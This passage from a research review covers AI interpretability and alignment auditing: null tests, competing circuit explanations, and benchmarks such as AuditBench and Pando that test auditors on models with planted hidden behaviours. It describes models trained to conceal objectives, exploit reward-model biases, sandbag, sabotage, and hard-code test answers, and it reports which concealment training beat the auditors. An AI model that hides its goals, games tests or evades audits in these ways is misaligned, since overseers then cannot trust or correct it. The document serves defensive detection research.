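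The other 4 points could be due to chance if the random networks differ enough from one another. If none of the 20 reaches 70%, *p* is 1/21, or 0.048. If two do, *p* is 3/21, or 0.14, and the researcher can't rule out that the result has nothing to do with training. In both cases, the estimated contribution of training is 4 points, which is the figure to report.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks each time:

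- For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random versions.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random versions.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, the random versions of a small Pythia model kept their trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than that.

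These results don't show that the other layers of BERT lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The sentiment result also doesn't show that training added nothing, since a real difference can fail to reach statistical significance. In every case, the probe's accuracy reflected information in the activations, but it would be a mistake to credit that accuracy to what the network had learned.

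The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can go wrong:

| Failure | What happens | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimation error | The result changes with the data or the random seed, or comes from running many tests | Ordinary statistics, such as confidence intervals and corrections for multiple tests |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly | Reporting how much error remains |
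| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Asking the network more questions, or permitting fewer kinds of explanation |
| Wrong quantity | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | Often a null network |

The random BERT combines estimation error with a wrong quantity.

### What a pass rules out

Beating a null network rules out the explanation that the result would have appeared without whatever the null removed. If every weight in the null is random, a pass shows that training contributed something. If the null keeps the trained embeddings, a pass shows that training the later layers contributed something too. Neither pass shows that the network uses the information, or that the researcher has described it correctly.

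For this reason, *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) requires a method of reading a model's neurons to pass two null tests before anyone interprets the readings. Seven other checks measure how much the readings depend on choices such as the number and length of the prompts, and the results limit how researchers may use the method. Researchers have to repeat all nine checks for each new model.

In a safety case, a null network helps to estimate the false-alarm rate *f*, but not the detection rate *d*. A method that never reported a hidden objective would pass every null test and still be useless. Random weights are also too easy a null. A reviewer needs to know how often the method raises a false alarm on a capable, fully trained model that has no hidden objective, and such a model will have many features that resemble the one the method is looking for.

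### Several explanations that fit equally well

Non-identifiability is harder to deal with, because every competing explanation may beat the null. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input *X* that is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy *X*, and the network outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1, so its output always equals its input.

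Suppose a researcher looks for a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero. A alone reproduces the network's output, B alone does too, and so do both together. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B, and no appeal to simplicity can break it because the two components are interchangeable. Forcing one component to 1 while the input is 0 does distinguish the three explanations:

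| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components matches every column. It is easy to see which interventions to try in this example, but in a large network, backup components may become active only on some inputs, and a researcher doesn't know in advance which interventions would reveal them.

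More interventions may not be enough, either. Méloux and colleagues searched the XOR network exhaustively and found two different algorithms that passed even the stricter test, which swaps internal values. They call two explanations incompatible if both account for the same behaviour by the same standards but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that such searches have also found incompatible explanations in random networks.

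*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes the same difficulty in published research. Two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind one behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right, and that their experiments differed too much to be compared.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

The stricter test becomes uninformative if the researcher may translate the activations in any way. Before swapping values, the researcher applies an alignment map, which translates a layer's activations into a new list of numbers and assigns some of these to each variable in the algorithm. After the swap, the researcher translates the list back into activations. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps that have the predicted result. Distributed alignment search usually allows only linear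 maps.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. These include:

- different inputs produce different activations in the layer (injectivity);
- some setting of the layer's activations can produce each possible output (surjectivity);
- the network and the algorithm give the same outputs when nobody intervenes.

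The reason is roughly that if every input produces distinct activations, a sufficiently flexible map can compute the correct value of any variable in the algorithm from them. It can then select activations that produce the required output. The map does the computing, and the network does little more than distinguish the inputs.

Sutter and colleagues applied flexible maps to language models with random weights, and the maps reached 100% accuracy on the task of completing sentences about Mary and John. These models can't do the task, so they don't even satisfy the last assumption. The maps also succeeded on the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task either. An earlier study had found that a small network's first layer was easier to match to the proposed algorithms than its later layers, but this pattern disappeared with more powerful maps.

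Restricting researchers to linear maps avoids this result, but only by assuming that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. A null network can at least expose the worst cases, where a map's score is worthless because it reaches 100% on both a trained network and a random one. Sutter and colleagues also found that as training progressed, a simpler map was enough for a perfect score. Researchers could therefore compare how complex a map each network needs, though they would still have to decide how much complexity is too much.

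### Is it enough to predict and control?

One reply to all this, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is to stop expecting a unique explanation. Physicists and engineers use simplified models they know are incomplete, and judge them by whether they work. An explanation of a network might likewise only need to predict what the network will do and help people change it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely takes this view.

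I find this persuasive for many purposes, but it makes the choice of predictions very important. Someone who believed that the two-component network runs on A alone would predict every ordinary output correctly. But if they switched off A to stop the network from outputting 1, B would still make it output 1.

An explanation can also work on the data where researchers found it but fail elsewhere. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing harmful requests that came from an autoencoder trained on chat conversations and did not carry over to ordinary web text. Safety cases depend on predictions about untested situations, where two explanations that agree on all the existing tests may disagree.

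Practical tests also need null comparisons. The autoencoders whose directions had to stay near their random starting points worked about as well for editing facts as fully trained ones. Someone who only wants to edit facts can use either kind, but the successful edits give no reason to think that the trained autoencoder's entries are the units in which the model stores those facts.

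## Can methods find a behaviour that was trained in on purpose?

Researchers measure how often a method finds a hidden behaviour by training a behaviour into a language model and giving the model, called a model organism, to an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is. Earlier researchers planted flaws in image classifiers. For example, they trained a classifier to rely on the background of a photograph instead of the animal in it, then checked whether saliency maps exposed the flaw. Behaviours planted in a language model can be much closer to those a safety case must rule out. But a language model can also answer questions about itself, which makes it harder to tell how much an interpretability method helped the auditor find the behaviour.

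### Making a model organism

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. One version flatters its users, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaves normally with everyone else.

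They installed each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they told another language model to act as PRISM-4 with the behaviour, collected 3,000 conversations designed to bring it out, and trained Llama to imitate the replies. They added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that Llama would behave normally otherwise. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained Llama on 40,000 documents, written by a language model, about fictional tests in which evaluators had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4. After this training, Llama behaved as the documents described when its instructions identified it as PRISM-4.

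Sheshadri and colleagues found that the document-trained models confessed to their hidden behaviour in reply to about 51% of test prompts, and the demonstration-trained models to about 9%. A model that confesses readily is a poor stand-in for one that conceals its goals. They therefore used a language model to elicit confessions, edited the confessions out of the replies, and trained the models on the edited versions. Half of the models were trained only to imitate the edited replies (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The other half were also trained on the original confessions as examples of what not to write, using a method called KTO, and these models confessed less.

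All 56 models still showed their behaviour more strongly than untrained Llama. But researchers can also train in behaviours they didn't intend. In the first version of AuditBench, about 11% of the KTO training examples contained a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. The models learned to write the user's next message after finishing their own replies, and did so in about a fifth of the audit transcripts that Sheshadri and colleagues checked. An auditor who correctly reported this behaviour would have been marked wrong because it wasn't in the answer key. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments.

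### The 2025 auditing game

The best-known test of this kind used a single model, a version of Claude with a hidden objective. In 2025, Anthropic gave the model to four teams of researchers and asked them to find out what was wrong with it.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's replies during training in place of a human judge. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 such mistakes, or biases. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, one was a preference for recipes that include chocolate, whether or not the dish calls for it. The researchers trained Claude on documents describing the biases, then trained it to exploit them and hide that it was doing so.

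They left a few biases out of the later training, so the model had only read about those. This helps show whether the model learned a general objective or a list of separate habits. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure on Llama with a simpler training method, and found that training on 46 biases also made the model exploit five others more often. The model had apparently learned something closer to a general objective of doing what reward models like than to separate habits such as putting chocolate in recipes.

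Three of the four teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and failed despite extensive efforts. The result suggests that access matters, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. The sample is also very small. If access made no difference and one team failed by chance, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without access.

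One successful technique did not use interpretability. Anthropic had trained the model to conceal its objective when writing as the assistant, but the training had not covered writing the user's side of a conversation. When researchers had the model write the user's next message, it revealed the objective in 1.2% of samples. A related technique, in which the model continues a passage about "the assistant" in the third person, worked in 11.4%. Neither worked on the Llama replication, which almost never revealed its objective after concealment training.

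Researchers also used sparse autoencoders and found features linked to the hidden objective that became active even on harmless requests. The autoencoder in that audit had been trained on the documents about the biases, which may have made relevant features easier to find. For the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used a standard autoencoder that had not been trained on those documents. One of its features was active when the model showed planted biases by quoting a country's population in brackets, adding needless decimal places, recommending a film or encouraging the user to vote. It was also active on the documents that described these biases.

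This is good evidence that the model represented these habits as related, but weaker evidence that an auditor would have found the objective, because Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so a label based on ordinary conversations would have been unhelpful. The researchers say they can't tell whether finding the feature would have helped an auditing team.

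Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, language-model agents played it repeatedly. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Success depended mainly on interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. However, Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on a new one.

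Auditors have also lost a game about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on tests than it could. Ten detection methods, including questioning the models, probing their activations and retraining them, failed to identify the sandbagging models reliably.

The 2025 game had no harmless model, so it could not show how often auditors raise false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two harmless models among the five in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They had trained the other three to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it. One researcher, working with an automated auditing agent, classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged the incriminating conversations, but averaging over about 2,100 transcripts per model obscured them.

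This audit examined the models' behaviour rather than their activations, and it was also small. It included only two harmless models, and an auditor who wrongly accused half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

### Thirteen sets of tools on 56 models

AuditBench runs thousands of short games instead of a single one. The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It can always chat with the model it is investigating, and in most configurations it gets one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must name ten possible hidden behaviours, and it succeeds if any is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the auditor 16 times on every model with each of 13 tool configurations.

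Three of the tools get a model to write something other than a normal reply. Text completion has it continue plain text outside any conversation, user sampling has it write the user's messages, and prefilling forces its reply to begin with chosen words. Each tool has a basic version, where the agent writes every prompt, and a scaffolded version, where another language model writes a batch of 20 or 100 prompts and the agent reads the results. The table shows AuditBench's reported success rates across all 56 models.

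| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from another automated auditor (Petri) | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. The five white-box tools, which use the model's internals, were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their value depended on how the models had been trained. On document-trained models with SFT concealment, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On demonstration-trained models with SFT concealment, they made almost no difference. With KTO concealment, they lowered the rate by 3.5 points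 on document-trained models and 3.8 points on demonstration-trained ones. Averaged over all four groups, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

Activation oracles and steering towards confession were the most useful of the five methods. On models that were trained on documents to have a behaviour and trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to conceal it, each did better than plain chat for 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit in any group of models.

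Much of the black-box tools' lead also depends on how the models were trained. Scaffolded text completion found the hidden behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT concealment and 82.6% with KTO. These models had learned their behaviour from plain documents, so having them write plain text may bring back the training material. On demonstration-trained models with KTO concealment, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Testing only document-trained models would have made the ranking of tools look much more decisive.

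A success rate on AuditBench differs somewhat from the detection rate *d* that a safety case needs. The agent is told that there is something to find and gets ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones. Every model has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. An agent that listed ten commonly suspected behaviours for any model, harmless or not, would sometimes succeed on the benchmark.

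### When a tool finds the evidence and the agent misses it

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by having a language model judge whether the tool's output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test didn't help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. Similarly, LaLonde's few accurate estimates were of little use to an economist who couldn't tell which ones were accurate.

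In two-thirds of the runs that offered basic text completion, the agent never used it. When the agent had prefilling, it often forced the model to begin with words the model would probably have written anyway. This seems to be why scaffolding helped so much.

Some tools also misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often falsely reported misbehaviour, which the agent then investigated. When given Petri's transcripts, the agent questioned the model about a third as often and missed some behaviours it would normally have found. For example, it detected a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs with plain chat, but in 37 with Petri's transcripts.

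At other times the agent saw the evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion. One planted behaviour was to cheat at impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The same tool, an autoencoder, worked well on a model that argues against proposals to regulate AI. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, the agent saw features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, so it asked about AI policy and identified the behaviour in 8 runs. The agent succeeded even more often with activation oracles (14 runs) and scaffolded text completion (15).

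Part of the gap may be due to Claude Haiku 4.5, since a more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence. Anyone who relies on the audit still needs to know how well the tool and the auditor work together. Tool developers benefit more from scoring the two separately, as *How to train your model organism* (2026) does, because a poor result then shows which one needs improvement.

### Newer tools

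Several newer methods compare a model with related models or train it further. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a model's weights with those of the model it was trained from and keeps only the strongest direction of change. This worked better than earlier methods on the AuditBench models trained on documents, but performed close to the baseline on those trained on demonstrations.

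*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) presents a way to test a model for a suspected behaviour. The researcher trains a small share of the model's weights to produce the behaviour and counts the steps this takes. Models that already have the behaviour need fewer steps. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they were based on, but the researcher needs to know which behaviour to test for.

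In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with known planted behaviours to train one adapter, a small set of additional weights that makes a model describe its own behaviour. They then attached the adapter to models it had not been trained on. An agent with this tool succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison and 44% for the best white-box tool. AuditBench's current version gives 58% for scaffolded text completion, so the adapter's lead may be smaller than it looks.

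On the Llama replication of the 2025 game, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 biases, while the unaltered model revealed 2. But the adapter never revealed the objective behind them, which was to get high scores from reward models. On the sandbagging models, where ten earlier methods had failed, 33% of the adapter's reports mentioned some form of sandbagging, compared with 16% on similar models without that behaviour. A single report is therefore weak evidence. If the probability of sandbagging were 50% beforehand, a report that mentioned it would raise that to only about two-thirds.

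### The elicitation confounder

If an agent with a sparse autoencoder discovers that a model flatters its users, the autoencoder may deserve no credit, because anyone who chats with the model for a few minutes will notice the flattery. The elicitation confounder is the mistake of crediting a white-box method with something that questioning would also have revealed. AuditBench partly guards against it by giving every agent the same ability to chat. But the agents can ask as many questions as their budget allows, and nobody has held constant how much the models reveal when asked.

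A related problem affects natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. These turn activations into a written explanation and learn by rebuilding the activations from that explanation. The explanation might be right only because the tool has inferred the model's input text, an objection known as text inversion.

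*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on three versions of the same base model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. All three received identical text. The explanations named the model's own word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations. The test doesn't show that finding the word requires the activations, because a good questioner might have got it out of the model.

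How long the tool itself is trained also matters. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that results on all their tests of these autoencoders improved early in training, but results on some of the auditing tests got worse if training continued for long. A good result therefore applies to the particular trained version that was tested.

### Pando: models that explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all

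In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) remove the elicitation confounder by controlling each model's statements about itself. They trained 720 small models, all based on Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, watching a film or flagging a policy violation. Each input describes a case with ten fields, such as a car's colour, mileage and price. Each model follows its own randomly drawn rule, a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields.

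One of the simplest rules is to buy a car if it is used and not if it is new. Given a white 2016 BMW with 450 horsepower, a cloth interior and a price of $37,259, in used condition, the model answers "yes". Zhong and colleagues trained three kinds of model:

- With faithful explanations, the model gives the true reason, as in "yes, because condition = Used".
- With unfaithful explanations, it makes the same kind of decision but gives a reason from a different rule that shares no fields with the real one. It might say "yes, because drivetrain = AWD".
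- With no explanations, it learns only to answer "yes" or "no", and what it writes after "yes, because" is usually empty or made up.

The auditor sees ten cases with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool on the same ten cases. GPT-5.1 works out a rule from this, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 new cases. The score is how often GPT-4.1's answers match the model's decisions. With examples alone, the auditor scores 94.4% on one-field rules, because ten examples are nearly enough to identify the rule. Its score falls to 57.2% with four fields, not far above guessing, because too many different rules fit the same ten cases.

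For the BMW, the tools produced the following output:

| Tool | Output |
| --- | --- |
| Relevance patching | Condition 7.85, price 6.82, year 4.80, horsepower 3.74, and lower scores down to colour at 0.91 |
| Logit lens | "Yes" among the leading tokens from the middle layers onwards |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features with labels such as "code structure and related programming concepts" |
| Asking for the reason | Nothing after "yes, because" |

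Relevance patching, a variant of attribution patching that uses a modified backward pass, ranks the right field first, but only by a small margin. The logit lens mainly shows that the model is about to output "yes", which the auditor already knows.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can add. Let *Y* be the model's decision on a new case *X*, *D* the ten examples, *V* the model's explanation and *W* the tool's output. For an auditor who makes the best possible use of the evidence,

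gain in accuracy from *W* ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)).

The quantity *I* measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for an auditor who already has the examples, the explanation and the new case. If the tool only repeats information already in these, *I* is zero and the tool can't improve the best possible accuracy. Raising that accuracy by five percentage points requires an *I* of at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms).

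The table gives the average scores. The accuracies have 90% confidence intervals of about ±2 points. The last column is an F1 score for naming the fields the rule uses, from models without explanations.

| What the auditor has besides the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful | Finding the fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
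| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2% |

Asking a model to explain its behaviour works better than any white-box tool when its explanations are true, but worse than looking at the examples alone when they are false. Relevance patching scores about the same in all three conditions, which makes it valuable to an auditor who doesn't know whether the explanations are true. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing, which maps how features influence one another on the way to the output, give no reliable gain in any condition.

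Relevance patching helped most when there was little other evidence. With three examples instead of ten, it beat examples alone by about ten points for models with no explanation or a false one.

Part of the gain may come from making up for weaknesses in GPT-5.1's reasoning. The bound describes an ideal auditor, but a language model can overlook a rule that fits its ten examples, and a tool may help it find that rule. Zhong and colleagues also ran an ordinary program that draws 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the examples, and takes a vote among the rest. It did not use the models' internals, but it scored 77.1% on models without explanations and 78.5% on those with false ones, where relevance patching scored 78.7%. The program has an advantage because it considers only decision trees, and the rule is one. Even so, relevance patching found the right fields considerably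 more often (78.4% against 68.0%), so it seems to add information about the models.

### Why gradients helped

To explain the ranking, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each tool gave to the five two-valued fields in 80 of the car-buying models. They calculated how much of the variation in these scores depended on the field, its value, and whether the rule used it.

| Tool | Which field it was | Whether the rule used it |
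| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance patching | 3% | 56% |
| Plain gradients | 5% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, most distinctive features | 33% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Gradients pick out the fields that affect the decision. An autoencoder feature for a car's condition activates when the text mentions the condition, whether or not the model uses it to decide. The logit lens has a similar problem, since it favours some field names over others for reasons unrelated to the rule.

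One objection is that Pando suits gradients unusually well. Every relevant fact appears by name in the input, and the auditor only has to work out which of ten labelled fields affect the answer, which is almost exactly what a gradient estimates. A behaviour such as hidden loyalty to a country has no labelled field. The models are also small, and Zhong and colleagues used autoencoders built for the original Gemma, so the features may not capture what the later training added. The ranking might also change if the rules were trained in differently.

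Zhong and colleagues accept that success on Pando doesn't guarantee success in harder settings, but they consider failures informative, as Gupta and colleagues do with InterpBench, because real audits are harder. They also gave a coding agent about 25 hours to improve the auditor. It tried 78 versions, including many with autoencoder features and other internal signals, and never found a better source of information than gradients. On models it had not used for development, its final version beat relevance patching by only one or two points. The tools therefore probably didn't fail because their output was poorly presented.

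The argument from failure is convincing when these tools are used to work out what a particular decision depended on. It is less convincing for open-ended searches, because Pando's auditor already has the list of ten fields and doesn't need a tool to suggest where to look. On AuditBench, the autoencoder was useful because it suggested AI regulation as a topic to an agent that had rarely asked about it.

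## Do results on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones?

A safety case needs an estimate of how often a method finds flaws that nobody planted, but researchers usually measure detection on flaws they trained into a model themselves, and that training may make the flaws unusually easy to find. Most model organisms come from narrow fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on data about one thing. Cloud and Slocum point out in *Narrow finetuning is different* (2025) that AI companies instead train on the internet and then on a diverse mixture of tasks. Narrow data leaves most of the model's behaviour outside the training objective, so odd side effects can develop unchecked. An economist might call this a lack of overlap, since planted flaws may resemble natural ones as little as the men in LaLonde's survey data resembled the trainees.

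### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such a side effect. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through a model before and after fine-tuning and recorded the middle layer's activations on the first five tokens. For each position *j*, they calculated the average difference

δ<sub>*j*</sub> = E<sub>*x*</sub>[*h*<sub>after,*j*</sub>(*x*) − *h*<sub>before,*j*</sub>(*x*)],

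where *x* is a text and *h* the list of activations. Comparing a model's internals with those of a related model in this way is called model diffing.

The differences revealed the topic of the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. One model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. When Minder and colleagues translated its δ into tokens, they got "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added a multiple of δ to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the reply mentioned a "cozy cat coffee". For a model trained to give risky financial advice, δ translated into "stocks" and "options".

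They tested 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An agent that saw these readings was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, training can reduce the network's errors by pushing its activations towards cakes at every position, whatever the text. When the researchers removed this constant push, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. A model that picked up a flaw from a few examples among millions of varied ones would probably be much less likely to develop such a push. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the push, although some models then learned the intended behaviour less well.

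### Matching how often the behaviour appears

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They trained 61 small models, based on OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, each to show one of three harmless behaviours: stating false facts about baking cakes (for example, that the oven should be at 450°F), favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the subject is military.

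Six of the seven training methods used by Szablewski and colleagues start from a finished model. They train it on demonstrations of the behaviour, on documents about it, or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one reply in a pair over the other. Each of these three approaches is used with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method, integrated training, is meant to be more realistic. OLMo's developers published all of its training data, so the researchers could rerun OLMo's original preference training with the behaviour written into less than 2.5% of about 378,000 pairs.

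A fair comparison of these training methods requires models that show the behaviour equally often. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor succeeds on 80% of document-trained models and 30% of demonstration-trained ones. If the first group shows its behaviour in 70% of relevant replies and the second in 20%, the auditor may have done better on the first group only because the behaviour appeared more often. AuditBench doesn't control for this frequency when it compares training methods.

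Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the models showed each behaviour at nearly the same rate. For each behaviour, almost all the models were within six percentage points of the integrated one. The rates were about 30% for cakes, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines. OLMo mentions submarines in 21% of replies on military subjects even without the extra training.

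They also checked that the behaviour rarely appeared in unrelated replies, and that a language model reading those replies could rarely guess it. The OLMo models trained on documents about submarines failed the second check, so the main results exclude them. This reduces the risk of an elicitation confounder.

### The spread between training methods

They then applied four white-box methods: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for how representations change between layers. In the main tests, all four used the differences between the model organism's activations and those of an ancestor, an earlier version of the same model.

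For the logit lens, a judge picked the tokens related to the behaviour from the 100 most likely, and the score was the total probability of the tokens picked. To see how high this score could get by chance, Szablewski and colleagues also applied each judge to models with a different behaviour. This is a placebo test, and they call the resulting threshold the noise floor. The table shows the scores at OLMo's last layer.

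| Training method | Cakes | Italian food | Submarines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated preference training | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.4% |
| Later preference training, mixed data | under 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Later preference training | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed data | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 68.7% |
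| Documents, mixed data | 2.1% | under 0.1% | excluded |
| Documents | 2.4% | under 0.1% | excluded |

The five submarine models mention submarines at similar rates (75% to 81%), but their scores differ by a factor of 20. The integrated model has the highest rate and the lowest score. For cakes, the easiest model to read was trained on documents; for Italian food, on mixed preference data; and for submarines, on demonstrations. A ranking based on one behaviour would therefore be misleading for another.

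Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering for nearly every behaviour on both base models. The ranking of the other training methods often differed between OLMo and Gemma. Submarine models were harder to read when trained on examples a language model wrote from scratch than when trained on adapted versions of existing conversations. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so chance variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the spread in scores. However, Szablewski and colleagues tried this only on the cake models, which were hard to read anyway.

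They also tried sparse autoencoders on twelve of the Gemma models, using unrelated prompts. Only one model scored above the noise floor.

The largest drop came from distillation, in which a clean student model learns from the replies of a teacher model that already has the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues made 96 students, each from a different base model than its teacher's, and again matched the behaviour rates. Activation oracles averaged 16.3% accuracy in identifying the behaviour in students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models. For students of teachers trained with DPO, accuracy was only 5.6%.

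If these accuracies were detection rates, they would matter to a safety case. With a 10% prior probability of a hidden objective and a 5% false-alarm rate, a search that found nothing would lower that probability to 6.4% at the higher accuracy, but only to 8.9% at the lower one.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data often have an unnatural style, which leaves a mark on the model. A student model distilled from its teacher's ordinary-sounding replies may never acquire that mark. But distillation doesn't always hide a behaviour. Activation oracles did well on students whose teachers had only been following written instructions, though some of these students also showed the behaviour in unrelated replies, which may have made it easier to find.

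### Does mixing in ordinary data hide the behaviour?

Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make behaviours harder to find. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it substantially lowered activation oracles' accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. Minder and colleagues had found that one part unrelated data to ten parts fine-tuning data could weaken the traces, while Szablewski and colleagues used equal parts.

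Differences in how strongly the models showed the behaviour may explain part of the disagreement. In Minder and colleagues' models, mixing sometimes weakened the behaviour itself, which may account for some of the fall in readability. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training of their mixed models until the behaviour was about as frequent as in their other models. But their models were also smaller than most of Minder and colleagues', and about 36% of the main dataset they used for mixing were duplicates. We can't tell from the comparison which of these differences is responsible.

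### What a reference model adds

Model diffing raised the scores substantially. For the submarine model trained on demonstrations alone, the logit lens gave related tokens a probability of 68.7% when applied to the difference from the ancestor, but about 0.001% when applied to the same layer of the model by itself.

The arithmetic of the logit lens helps to explain why. Suppose that, on ordinary text, "submarine" scores 15 points below the likeliest next token, and that training raises its score by 3 everywhere. It is still 12 points behind, so it is only e<sup>−12</sup>, or about 0.000006, times as likely as the leading token. Subtracting the reference model's activations removes what the two models have in common, including most of the information about the text. The 3-point increase may then be the largest effect left. The logit lens also rescales activations to a standard size before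 converting them into tokens, so even a small difference can produce a clear reading.

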